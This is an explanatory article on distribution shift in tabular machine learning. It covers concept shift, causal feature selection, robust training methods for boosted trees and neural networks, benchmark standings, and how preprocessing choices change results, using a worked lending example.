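The improved model was about 80% accurate in Puerto Rico, but predicting a low income for everyone there might have done better. In the full table, 89.4% of people in Puerto Rico earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California, although the mix of sex and race is similar. If the test rows had the same proportions, this simple baseline would have been right about 89% of the time. Proficiency in English may have helped mainly by identifying a low-income population, whether or not language determines pay there. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and it shows that adding a well-chosen column can remove much of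 a loss in accuracy without identifying what caused the shift.

Adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows from the group the tree identified improved accuracy more than adding 250 rows chosen at random.

### Why one model may not suit both populations

Under pure covariate shift, a model that has learned p(y|x) correctly is right everywhere, so it makes sense to look for one robust model. Under concept shift, there may be no such model. A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs an estimate of 16% for the lower income level before the recession and 34% after it, but a model that uses only income gives the same estimate in both periods. An estimate of 25% is nine points wrong each time, and moving it closer to one true rate moves it away from the other. Robust training can determine the compromise, but the lender needs another column or labelled rows from the new period to get both rates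 right.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* and study models that adapt quickly. They wrote each row as text and used a large language model to convert the text into numbers, called an embedding. Models trained on the embeddings weren't reliably more robust without adaptation, but they adapted well to a new population with as few as 32 labelled rows.

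Unlabelled rows may not even reveal the problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a monitor that watches for harmful shifts in the inputs of tabular foundation models. The paper creates pure concept shift by swapping the labels of the test rows and leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, yet on nine of ten datasets the monitor's detection score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. No monitor without labels could do better here. Real concept shifts tend to be less extreme and to come with some change in the features. A recession that raises defaults probably also lowers recorded incomes, so a lender might get some warning.

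### Altered photographs and altered rows

Image researchers can make a shifted test set without collecting new data by blurring, rotating or cropping photographs. The labels stay correct because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Text researchers can replace words with synonyms. *Missingness Augmentation* (2021) explains that such alterations rely on the statistical dependence between pixels or between words, and that columns in medical, financial and biological tables have no comparable spatial or sequential order. *HyperTab* (2023), which proposes a neural network for small tables, states that an alteration must never change the class and finds no standard way to ensure this for tables.

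If a researcher changes a loan applicant's income from £20,000 to £40,000, the row describes a different applicant, and nobody knows whether that applicant would have defaulted. *Missingness Augmentation* and *HyperTab* both discuss altering rows to get more training data, but the same problem arises with test data. A researcher who can't create shifted rows with trustworthy labels has to find a second real population, which takes more work than blurring test images.

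Recording errors are an exception. If a clerk mistypes an income or leaves it blank, the applicant's loan still turns out the same way, so the label stays correct. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) alters images with motion blur, frosted-glass effects and rotation, among other changes, and alters tables by reducing the quality and completeness of their columns. The altered tables imitate a worse record of the same people, so they can't represent a different population or a changed economy.

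Deleting a whole column also keeps the labels correct, and *HyperTab* compares it to cropping a picture. In TabFSBench, Cheng and colleagues deleted a single column, the columns most relevant to the label, the least relevant columns, or a random selection, then tested four categories of tabular model and large language models. Most models did poorly, and performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the deleted columns.

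A column can also disappear at the same time as the distribution shifts. If the lender's unemployment column disappears and nothing else changes, the best estimate for the lower income level is the old average of 16%, which is less precise than before but correct on average. If the column disappears during the recession, the correct average is 34% and the lender has no way to know it. A column that appears after training causes less trouble because the old model can ignore it, but the lender gains nothing from it until some of the new loans have outcomes.

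### Do causal features generalize better?

Some columns might be safer to predict from than others when the population changes. A causal feature influences the outcome, as smoking influences the risk of diabetes. An anti-causal feature is a consequence of the outcome, as high blood pressure can be of diabetes. According to causal theory, if a table contains all the direct causes of an outcome, and the new population differs only through changes in the features, the outcome will depend on those causes in the same way as before. A model that uses only the causes then has the smallest possible worst-case error over such changes, however large.

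Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the prediction on 16 tabular tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. For each task, they used research on the subject to sort the columns by their relationship to the outcome. The strictest set held only columns that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. A wider set, called arguably causal, added columns where the influence was plausible or could run both ways. For diabetes, the strict set had four of the 25 columns (education, former smoking, sex and marital status), and the arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet. They then trained standard models and robust-learning methods on each set, tuned them on ID rows and tested them on OOD rows. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check those results.

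Models that used every column had the best ID and OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to the strict causal set did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. The shift gap, which is the accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new population, was significantly smaller with all columns in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal columns only for hospital mortality, because the causal model predicted the more common label. In all five tasks with anti-causal columns, adding them to the causal ones improved OOD accuracy. Eight tasks had enough training sources to test methods designed to learn causal relationships, such as invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every source. None of these methods beat standard training on the arguably causal columns.

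The strict causal sets were sometimes tiny, which weakens that comparison. In two hospital tasks they had five columns out of 7,491, so a model using them lost information along with any unstable relationships. The arguably causal sets give a fairer test, and their shift gaps were indistinguishable from those of the full tables in 15 tasks. Nastl and Hardt also removed columns at random, 500 times per task, and found almost no subset that beat the full table. The exception was a task that predicts whether students answer questions correctly, where dropping the column for the tested skill improved OOD accuracy even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

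Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that tables like these meet its assumptions. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the tasks where causal columns had done worst. Many columns classed as causal, including place of birth and race for predicting income, showed the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal columns hardly shifted. They conclude that either the classification was wrong or the tables omit some causes. They also simulated data in which an outcome depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all features did better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature did better when those relationships reversed sign.

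The simulation shows that causal selection can work, though a complete reversal is a severe test. Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether each relationship was stable before calling a column causal. But a modeller facing an unseen population can check stability only across the training sources, and some tables have only one source.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain the result through hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. Local unemployment is one if it both lowers incomes and raises defaults. The number of empty shops near an applicant's address wouldn't cause defaults, but it would track unemployment, so it would supply some of the missing information. Discarding it as non-causal would make the lender's predictions worse. In a simulation with a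 known hidden confounder, adding such columns reduced both the prediction error and the concept shift.

On eight TableShift tables, XGBoost's average out-of-distribution accuracy was 69.9% with the strict causal columns, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. The shift gaps were −11.3, −8.1 and −8.2 points. Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal columns, and the remaining columns added little on average.

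Reddy and colleagues' direct measurements of concept shift are less reliable. They estimated how much knowing a row's source reveals about its label once the features are known, and got values of about 1.9 to 2.1 for seven of the eight tables. For a yes-or-no label this quantity can't exceed 1 bit. With E for the source, information theory also ties it to their other three measurements:

I(Y; E|X) = I(X; E|Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E)

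For hospital readmission, the right-hand side is 0.107 + 0.068 − 0.097 = 0.078, while the reported value is 2.032. Across the eight tables, the same sum ranges from 0.02 to 0.42. These values are still above zero, which fits the claim that several kinds of shift occur together, but they do not support the idea that concept shift is much larger than the other kinds.

Columns that track a hidden cause help only while they keep tracking it. If the city starts paying owners to fill empty shops, the lender's model will underestimate unemployment and approve too many loans. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) warns that boosted trees are flexible enough to fit patterns that depend on hidden confounders, so it changes the training to make the trees learn more slowly from the strongest patterns shared across many columns, where a widespread hidden cause is likely to show up. Reddy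 and colleagues would have the lender use the traces of a hidden cause, while this method suppresses them. Which is better depends on whether the next shift changes only how common the hidden cause is or also how it shows up in the columns, and a lender with data from a single period can't tell in advance.

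## Does the contest between neural networks and boosted trees hold the work back?

Researchers designed most robust-learning methods for neural networks, while boosted trees were for years the stronger predictors on tables. If the methods don't work with trees, a lender has to choose between a weaker model with a robust method and a stronger model without one. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) called existing robust losses incompatible with tree ensembles (a loss measures how wrong a prediction is). Whether they were right depends on how trees learn and on what each robust method needs from the model.

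### How boosted trees learn

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether income is above £30,000. It gives the same number to every row in a final group, called a leaf. *Era Splitting* (DeLise, 2023) describes the standard way to grow a tree. The program tries each column and each threshold that would divide the rows differently, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats the search in each resulting group.

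A boosted model adds trees one at a time:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η f_m(x)

Here F_{m−1} is the score from the trees so far, f_m is the new tree, and η is a learning rate, usually well below 1. To build the new tree, XGBoost computes two numbers for each row. The gradient g says how fast the loss would change if the row's score rose slightly, and h is the second derivative, which says how fast g itself would change. For a yes-or-no label y and an estimated probability p, the usual loss gives g = p − y and h = p(1 − p). With G and H for the sums of g and h over the rows in a leaf, the leaf's value is

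−G / (H + λ)

where λ is a constant that shrinks the values of leaves with little data. XGBoost rates a possible split by G²/(H + λ) for the left group, plus the same quantity for the right group, minus the same quantity for the undivided rows.

The loan table from earlier has 1,000 loans and one column, which records whether the applicant had a late payment. We start with a 50% probability of default for everyone, and set λ = 0 and η = 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

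| | Late payment | No late payment | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| G | −30 | 280 | 250 |
| H | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| G²/H | 12 | 448 | 250 |
| Leaf value | +0.4 | −1.6 | |
| Estimated default rate after one tree | 60% | 17% | |
| Estimated default rate after two trees | 60% | 11% | |

The split scores 12 + 448 − 250 = 210, so it is worth making. After two trees the estimates are already close to the true rates of 60% and 10%.

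In this procedure, the loss enters only through g and h, which describe predictions, and a search chooses the thresholds. A neural network is instead trained by computing how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusting all the weights at once. This calculation doesn't help set a tree's thresholds, because moving one from £30,000 to £30,001 usually moves no row from one side to the other, so the loss stays the same and the derivative is zero.

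### What trees do outside the training range

Suppose the lender's table has a column for local unemployment, which ranged from 4% to 10% in the training data, and the highest threshold on that column in any tree is 9.5%. Every tree then gives the same output at 10% and 14% unemployment. The model's prediction is the sum of those outputs, so it stays the same however far unemployment rises above 9.5%.

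If the default rate rose two points with each point of unemployment and reached 20% at 10% unemployment, the top of the training range, the same trend would put it at 28% at 14% unemployment. The trees would still predict about 20%. A standard neural network is made of linear pieces and extends the last one, so it might get close to 28%. But if the government starts paying borrowers' instalments once unemployment passes 12%, the default rate could fall, and the network would then have the larger error. Nobody can tell from training data that stop at 10% whether the trend will continue.

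The same single-column splits are a large part of why trees suit tables. In *TabFM*, a report on a tabular foundation model from Google, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) credit them with handling mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales well. For example, replacing income with its logarithm leaves the order of the applicants unchanged, so a tree can make the same splits.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

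Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average loss with the worst loss over a set of plausible distributions. Group DRO takes this set from known groups in the training data, such as hospitals, cities or kinds of borrower. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, write its objective as

min over θ of max over e of E_e[ℓ(x, y; θ)]

where θ is the model's parameters, e is a training group and ℓ is the loss. The usual algorithm for networks gives each group a weight q_e and alternates between two updates:

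1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(γ L_e), where L_e is the group's current loss and γ is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Move the network's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, Σ q_e L_e.

Suppose salaried borrowers have a loss of 0.3, self-employed borrowers have a loss of 0.9, and each group has a weight of 50%. With γ = 1, the new weights are 35% and 65%. Step sizes in practice are much smaller, but the weight keeps moving towards the group with the larger loss.

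Group DRO can give odd results under concept shift. In the recession example, applicants with one recorded income defaulted 16% of the time before the recession and 34% of the time after it. If a model gives them all the estimate c, its expected squared error in a period with default rate r is r(1 − r) + (c − r)². This is 0.134 + (c − 0.16)² before the recession and 0.224 + (c − 0.34)² after it. The later period has the larger error at every estimate between 16% and 34%, so group DRO gives 34%, and the earlier loans have no effect on the estimate. Standard training on 900 loans from before the recession and 100 from after it would give 17.8%.

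Freni and colleagues warn that the noisiest group can dominate in this way. One remedy is to minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is its error minus the lowest error any model could reach on it. In the example, the regrets are (c − 0.16)² and (c − 0.34)², so the best estimate is 25%.

Group DRO's guarantee covers new populations that are mixtures of the training groups. A lender that trained on salaried and self-employed borrowers is protected if their proportions change, but the guarantee doesn't extend to students whose risk follows a different pattern.

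Other versions of DRO need no groups. One of them, CVaR (conditional value at risk), minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted rows, say the worst 10%. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows how to add such losses to a network's training code with three extra lines.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the data, meaning a set of numbers computed from the features, on which one classifier is the best for every training source. Testing this directly would require finding the best classifier for each source at every step. The practical version, which *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) sets out, replaces the test with a penalty. It multiplies the model's score F(x) by a dummy number w fixed at 1 and minimises

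Σ over e of [ R_e(F) + λ (d/dw R_e(wF) at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the average loss in source e and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. If the lender's scores are too extreme for one city, shrinking them would reduce the loss there. The derivative for that city is then different from zero, and the model pays a penalty until it finds scores that no city would want to rescale.

Training a network on this objective requires differentiating the penalty, which itself contains a derivative, with respect to all the network's weights. Standard neural network software can do this, but the theoretical case for the method is weak. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that with nonlinear data the method can fail catastrophically unless the test data sufficiently resemble the training data. In the paper's setting, the method offers no fundamental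 improvement over standard training.

### Alignment methods: DANN and CORAL

Alignment methods are meant to make the representation look the same in every source, so that what the model learns from it may carry over.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. The first layers turn a row into a representation, one output predicts the label from it, and another output predicts which source the row came from. Training makes the source output more accurate, but reverses the sign of its gradient at the first layers, so those layers change in the direction that makes the source harder to predict. If training succeeds, the representation can still be used to predict default but no longer to identify the city.

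CORAL (correlation alignment) has no guesser. It adds a penalty for differences between the covariance matrices of the representation in two sources A and B:

‖C_A − C_B‖² / 4d²

where the numerator is the sum of squared differences between matching entries and d is the number of values in the representation. With more than two sources, the penalty averages over pairs.

Both methods work by adjusting a layer of numbers inside the model. A boosted tree has no such layer because it works directly on the table's columns, which training cannot change. CORAL was originally a method for fixed features. It applies a linear transformation to the training rows so that their covariances match those of the new data, and a lender could do this before training trees. However, the transformation requires feature values from the new population. It also mixes the columns, so "income" becomes a blend of income,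 loan size and job code, and single-column splits lose much of their advantage.

Alignment may also be unsuitable for many tables. If 10% of borrowers default in one city and 40% in another, a representation that predicts default well should be distributed differently in the two cities, and forcing the distributions to match removes useful information. Matching the features also does not correct for a change in p(y|x), which caused most of the large losses that Liu and colleagues measured on their shifted tables.

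### Can robust losses work with trees?

| Method | What it changes in training | What it needs from the model | Route to boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and CVaR | The weight of each row | The loss of each row or group | Multiply g and h by the row's weight |
| IRM | Adds a penalty to the loss | The derivative of the penalty with respect to the predictions, passed back into the model | Possible in principle, with a rough approximation |
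| DANN | The internal representation | A representation that can change in small steps | None |
| CORAL | The internal representation | The same, unless it transforms fixed columns | Only as a step before training |

Gardner and colleagues' reason was that the robust losses need a continuous function to optimise, such as a neural network. This is true for alignment but not for DRO. A boosted model can use row weights when it computes each leaf value, which becomes −Σ w g / (Σ w h + λ), and the usual packages already accept these weights. A program could add a few trees, measure the loss in each group, update the group weights by the formula above, and repeat.

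Boosting started with reweighting. AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm, gives more weight at each round to the rows that the model so far gets wrong. *A Distributionally Robust Boosting Algorithm* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2019) showed that AdaBoost in effect solves a DRO problem and used this connection to derive a more general boosting method. The method compared well with widely used boosting methods in a test on credit card defaults. This boosted form of DRO was published three years before the 2022 claim of incompatibility.

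The 2022 experiments by Gardner and colleagues included something similar. One of the fairness methods they ran used boosted trees as its underlying model. That method reduces fair classification to a series of reweighted ordinary problems.

*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Python library that offers 14 forms of distributionally robust optimization and fits the tree versions by modifying LightGBM or XGBoost. According to the paper, only approximate algorithms exist for tree ensembles, but the same is true of neural networks, so trees are at no special disadvantage in this respect.

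IRM is less clear-cut. For the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the derivative inside the penalty is the average of (p − y)F over the rows of a source. This depends on the model only through its predictions, so a program can calculate how the penalty changes with each row's score and pass the result to XGBoost as a custom gradient. But the leaf formula treats each row's loss as separate, while the penalty depends on all the rows of a source together, so the resulting leaf values could be poor steps.

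Boosting also has a limitation that no choice of loss removes, because earlier trees stay in the sum. If group weights shift towards self-employed borrowers after 50 trees, later trees can only add corrections to the first 50, whereas a network can revise everything it has learned. Changing the group weights also has little effect on flexible models of either kind once they predict nearly all their training rows correctly, because every group then has a small training loss.

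Some robust boosting methods address outliers rather than distribution shift. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) changes only XGBoost's loss, to reduce the influence of rows with very large prediction errors, such as one where an income has an extra zero. DRO gives such rows more influence, so the two kinds of robustness conflict on a table with recording errors. The paper does confirm that XGBoost's loss is easy to replace.

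### Tree methods that look for stable splits

With trees, a method can also intervene in the choice of splits. One method for networks updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in every training source. The equivalent for trees is to prefer splits that work in every source.

Liao, Wu and Yan (2023) wrote in *Invariant Random Forest* that recent research on generalising to new distributions had dealt only with neural networks. Their method penalises splits whose behaviour varies between sources. It uses a random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, unlike a boosted model. They reported better results than ordinary tree models on synthetic and real data.

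DeLise replaced the splitting rule in boosted trees. The usual rule scores a split on all rows pooled, while DeLise's rules score it by how well it works across separate periods, or eras. The new rules beat standard boosted trees on a stock market dataset from Numerai, the company that partly funded the research. DeLise knew of only one related work on trees, by Liao and colleagues.

Freni and colleagues adapted random forests to the min-max objective of group DRO. Their simplest version grows the trees in the ordinary way, then resets the leaf values to minimise the largest group error. Changing the objective changes the predictions, as with the 16% and 34% default rates above. They simulated three training sources that differed in both p(x) and p(y|x), and compared the squared error of each method over 100 runs. Their forest's error was 2.25, compared with 6.97 for an ordinary random forest,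 which makes no attempt at robustness, and 11.88 for a neural network with group DRO. They designed the simulation themselves, it was simple, and neural results depend heavily on tuning, so the comparison is better evidence that a tree version of group DRO is feasible than that it is generally superior.

*Constrained Random Forest for Domain-Generalizable Classification* (2026) adds a constraint that favours relationships that are stable across sources, and reports better robustness than competing methods. Robust trees therefore exist, but they are few, and most appeared after 2022.

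### The 2022 study of subgroup accuracy

Gardner and colleagues trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tables. Seven of the models were robust-learning methods applied to a plain neural network: two versions each of DRO and DORO (a form of DRO that guards against outliers), group DRO, and two others. Three were fairness methods using boosted trees. The rest were four standard tree ensembles, including XGBoost and LightGBM, and three simple baselines, one of them a plain neural network with standard training.

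The tables ranged from 1,000 German credit records to 499,350 rows of census data on income. In each, Gardner and colleagues used two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex, to divide people into four groups. Their main measure of robustness was worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy among the four groups. They reasoned that a population shift towards the worst group would expose this weakness.

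Tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness methods on all eight tables, although their training did not account for groups. On three of the four largest tables, XGBoost had significantly higher overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy than group DRO and one other form of DRO. Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two tables, and neither lead was statistically significant.

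The robust methods were also sensitive to how the researchers chose among configurations. Picking the DRO or group DRO configuration with the best CVaR, a robust measure, could give much lower worst-group accuracy than picking the most accurate one. The selection measure made little difference for trees.

XGBoost was much faster to train than DRO. On the census income table, searching 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one day on a CPU, or about 7 seconds each. Searching 3,250 configurations of DRO took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

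The experiment compares trees under standard training with networks under both standard and robust training. It has no trees trained with a DRO loss, so it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the loss, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they showed only what robust methods achieve in widely used configurations. All four groups were also in the training data, which makes the test easier than moving to a new hospital or a later year.

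Gardner and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared trees with robust neural networks, although researchers commonly tested those networks on tabular data. A lender that already used an XGBoost model would have learned from the earlier papers whether group DRO improved a neural network, but not whether the resulting network was better than its XGBoost model.

### The contest on randomly split data

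Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) compared trees and neural networks on 45 tables, limiting training to 10,000 rows in their main experiments, and found that trees still did better on typical medium-sized data. McElfresh and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 176 tables in TabZilla. They thought researchers overemphasised the contest, because on many tables the two kinds of model performed about equally, or lightly tuning a boosted tree mattered more than choosing between the two.

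TabArena, which started in 2025, is the main regularly updated leaderboard. Each method trains on a random two thirds of each of 51 tables and predicts the rest, and this is repeated with different random splits. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarises how often each method beats the others, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. A method rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full standings of 99 methods as of October 2026. The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, if the best method were used for each table.

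| Rank | Method | Kind of model | Elo | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| 21 | RealMLP | Neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| 24 | TabM | Neural network trained on each table | 1,422 | 16.2% |
| 25 | LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
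| 27 | CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| 36 | XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |

The trees and the networks trained on each table benefited from tuning and from combining several configurations, while the two foundation models ran at their default settings.

Neural networks and boosted trees are close to tied. RealMLP leads LightGBM by 65 points, so it would win about 59% of comparisons, and TabM would win only slightly more than half. Kumo-Tabular, however, would beat LightGBM about 96% of the time. Foundation models also now beat ensembles of different kinds of models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the strongest version of its model wins 79% of TabArena's splits against one version of AutoGluon 1.6, a system that combines many models, and 82% against another.

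The top rankings change quickly. Kong and colleagues ranked TabFM first among foundation models at default settings in a pool of 67 methods, but it was sixth in the October pool.

Results outside TabArena are less one-sided. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada et al., 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Foundation models had the best average ranks, and at least one was among the top five models on 88 of the tables, compared with 57 for tree models. But the ten models with the best average ranks, including CatBoost and LightGBM, did not differ significantly from each other. The comparison left out the newest models, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5, which might have done significantly better. The TabICLv2 foundation model took a median of 24 seconds to predict 1,000 rows and LightGBM took 0.02 seconds, a difference that matters when scoring millions of loans.

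### Would one shared architecture have helped?

Researchers argued about architectures for images and text as well as for tables. Image researchers moved from convolutional networks to transformers, and text researchers from recurrent networks to transformers. But every serious candidate for images and text was a neural network trained by gradient descent, so a loss or penalty written for one network ran on the next with few changes. For tables, the strongest models were boosted trees, which needed their own version of each method.

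This explains the shortage of robust methods for trees fairly well. Group DRO takes a few extra lines of code for a network, while a boosted version required a custom training loop or changes to LightGBM. The mathematics had been available for years, so the barrier was effort and habit. It also helps explain why robust methods had little influence on people who worked with tables, since they would have had to give up accuracy to use them.

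The contest between neural networks and boosted trees does not explain the lack of tabular data in shift benchmarks. Measuring a shift gap requires only a model's predictions, so it is as easy for XGBoost as for a neural network. Taori and colleagues measured 204 image models without first settling which was best. Koh and colleagues left the police-stop data out of WILDS because they found no drop in performance that better training could repair, and the choice of model played no part in that decision.

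Researchers also studied distribution shift without waiting for a winner. TableShift, WhyShift and Wild-Tab all appeared in 2023, when boosted trees still led most comparisons and the debate over whether neural networks could beat them was most intense. Foundation models took the lead on randomly split tables only later.

The lead of tabular foundation models has changed what a robust method would have to do. These models are neural networks, so their developers could apply group DRO, IRM and the alignment methods during training. A lender that uses one at its default settings does not train it, so the lender cannot apply these methods and can only choose which labelled loans to give the model as examples.

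## How much do preprocessing choices change the result?

Before training an image model, researchers usually resize the photographs to a fixed number of pixels and put their brightness on a standard scale. For text, they run a tokeniser, a program that splits text into words and pieces of words. Preparing a table takes many more decisions, and the work can include assembling the table from separate files. Gardner and colleagues built their sepsis table from more than 40,000 files and their table on lead in children's blood from nearly 100.

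| Step | Common options | In the lender's file |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding categories | One yes-or-no column per category (one-hot), an arbitrary number per category, or the category's average label (target encoding) | City |
| Scaling | Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, or replace each value with its rank | Income |
| Binning | Cut a number into bands | Income band |
| Missing values | Fill with the mean, add a "missing" category, or add a column that marks the gap | Blank income |
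| Identifiers | Drop them, keep them as numbers, or replace them with summaries of the rows that share them | Customer number |
| New features | Ratios, counts, averages per category | Loan size divided by income |

### One column that rises by 20

Suppose the lender's income column, in thousands of pounds, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the training data. Standard scaling turns an income of 60 into (60 − 50)/10 = +1. A year later every recorded income is 20 higher, so the new mean is 70. A scaler frozen after training still subtracts 50, so the new applicants average +2. A scaler refitted on the new applicants subtracts 70, so they average 0, just as the old applicants did. Refitting removes the change from the model's inputs, so anyone monitoring those inputs won't see it.

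Which scaler is right depends on why the incomes rose. If every applicant got a raise of £20,000, an applicant on 70 is as safe as an applicant on 70 was before, and the lender should keep the frozen scaler. If the lender's new form merely counts an allowance of £20,000 that everybody was already receiving, an applicant on 70 is as risky as one on 50 used to be, and the lender should refit. The choice also decides what kind of shift the model faces:

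| Why incomes rose | With the frozen scaler | With the refitted scaler |
|---|---|---|
| A real raise | Covariate shift only | Concept shift only |
| A new form | Covariate and concept shift | No shift |

How much of a loss is attributed to covariate shift and how much to concept shift therefore depends on the preprocessing as well as on the applicants. The income column looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the lender needs outside knowledge, such as a memo about the form, or some loans from the new period with known outcomes.

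Rescaling a feature does not affect boosted trees if the scaling is fixed in advance, because a split at an income of 60 becomes a split at +1. Refitting the scaling on new data can change their predictions, though. An applicant with an income of 65 has a value of +1.5 under the fixed scaling, above the split, but −0.5 after refitting, below it.

Binning incomes and filling in missing ones cause similar problems. If incomes are normally distributed, a top band that held 10% of the training rows holds about 76% of the new rows, and a model given only the band can't distinguish between those applicants' incomes. If the lender fills blank incomes with the training mean of 50, they scale to 0 while the other new applicants average +2, so applicants who left income blank look unusually poor.

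### Categories absent from training

When the lender opens in a new city, the training file has no rows for it. One-hot encoding typically puts a zero in every city column, which never happened in training. Arbitrary numbering might make it city 58, and a tree would then group it with whichever cities have high numbers. Target encoding replaces each city with its default rate in the training data, usually calculated from other rows so that a loan's own outcome does not leak into its features. A new city has no default rate yet, so it usually gets the overall rate, 25% in the earlier loan table. That is a reasonable guess, but the model can't distinguish it from a 25% rate measured from many loans. Text models have less trouble with new words because a tokeniser splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces.

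Target encoding can also go out of date for cities the lender knows well. If a recession pushes a city's default rate from 16% to 34%, the column still contains 0.16. The lender can refit a scaler as soon as new applications arrive, but it can't refit a target encoding until it knows which borrowers defaulted.

Random splits rarely reveal problems with unseen categories, because most categories appear in both the training and test rows. *Beyond IID* describes changes to existing model code that were needed to handle unseen categories properly once the benchmark went beyond random splits.

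### A hospital that changed its record system

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest measurement of how preprocessing affects results under a real shift. It uses the first 24 hours of records from 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. In 2008 the hospital switched to different record software, which stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to 220045. A table with one column per code therefore had a heart-rate column that became empty in 2008 and another that had been empty until then.

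Nestor and colleagues froze their scaler after training, added columns marking missing values, and compared four ways of representing 181 laboratory and bedside measurements. With the raw codes, a random forest's AUC fell by as much as 0.29. When experts had grouped the codes into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate and blood glucose, the drop was only 0.06. For predicting a stay of more than three days, the drops were 0.10 with the raw codes and 0.03 with the clinical concepts.

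Automatic methods did less well. Principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few, did worse than the raw codes. Matching the codes' descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped two of the four models somewhat, but not the random forest.

Most models with raw codes did not recover quickly, even when Nestor and colleagues retrained them every year on all earlier data. Rows from before 2008 had nothing in the new columns, so the models had to learn what those columns meant from a year or two of patients. The experts' grouping solved this problem, but it required knowing both systems. A hospital has that knowledge when it installs new software, before it has any new outcomes. But grouping codes wouldn't help with a change in the patients or their treatment.

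### Ten Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where companies post data and contestants compete to predict hidden labels. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, started with 77 popular competitions and kept ten, mostly from finance. They ran seven models on each dataset with three kinds of preprocessing:

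- **Standard.** Fill missing numbers with the mean, make missing categories a category of their own, drop constant columns and take the logarithm of heavily skewed numeric labels.
- **Expert.** Reproduce the features from one of the competition's top solutions, calculated from training rows only.
- **Expert with test rows.** Build the same features, but also use the unlabelled test rows where the original contestants did.

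They submitted the predictions to Kaggle and recorded where each would have finished. A score of 0.90 means that the model beat about 90% of the contestants. The averages after extensive tuning were:

| Model | Standard | Expert | Expert with test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| LightGBM | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| MLP-PLR (neural network) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
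| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GRANDE (tree-network hybrid) | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ResNet (neural network) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Tschalzev and colleagues concluded that expert features changed the rankings considerably, which is true of individual datasets. But the order of the averages barely changed, with XGBoost narrowly passing CatBoost for first place. The gap between the best and worst averages changed more. Excluding ResNet, it shrank from 27 points with standard preprocessing to 9 points with expert features.

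Two competitions show how much preprocessing can change the results on a single dataset. On insurance claims from BNP Paribas Cardif, CatBoost scored 0.99 with standard preprocessing, and no other model passed 0.59. With expert features, all seven models scored at least 0.99. On customer transactions from Santander, GRANDE ranked in the middle with 0.50 under standard preprocessing. With expert features it rose to 0.96, while the next best model reached 0.56.

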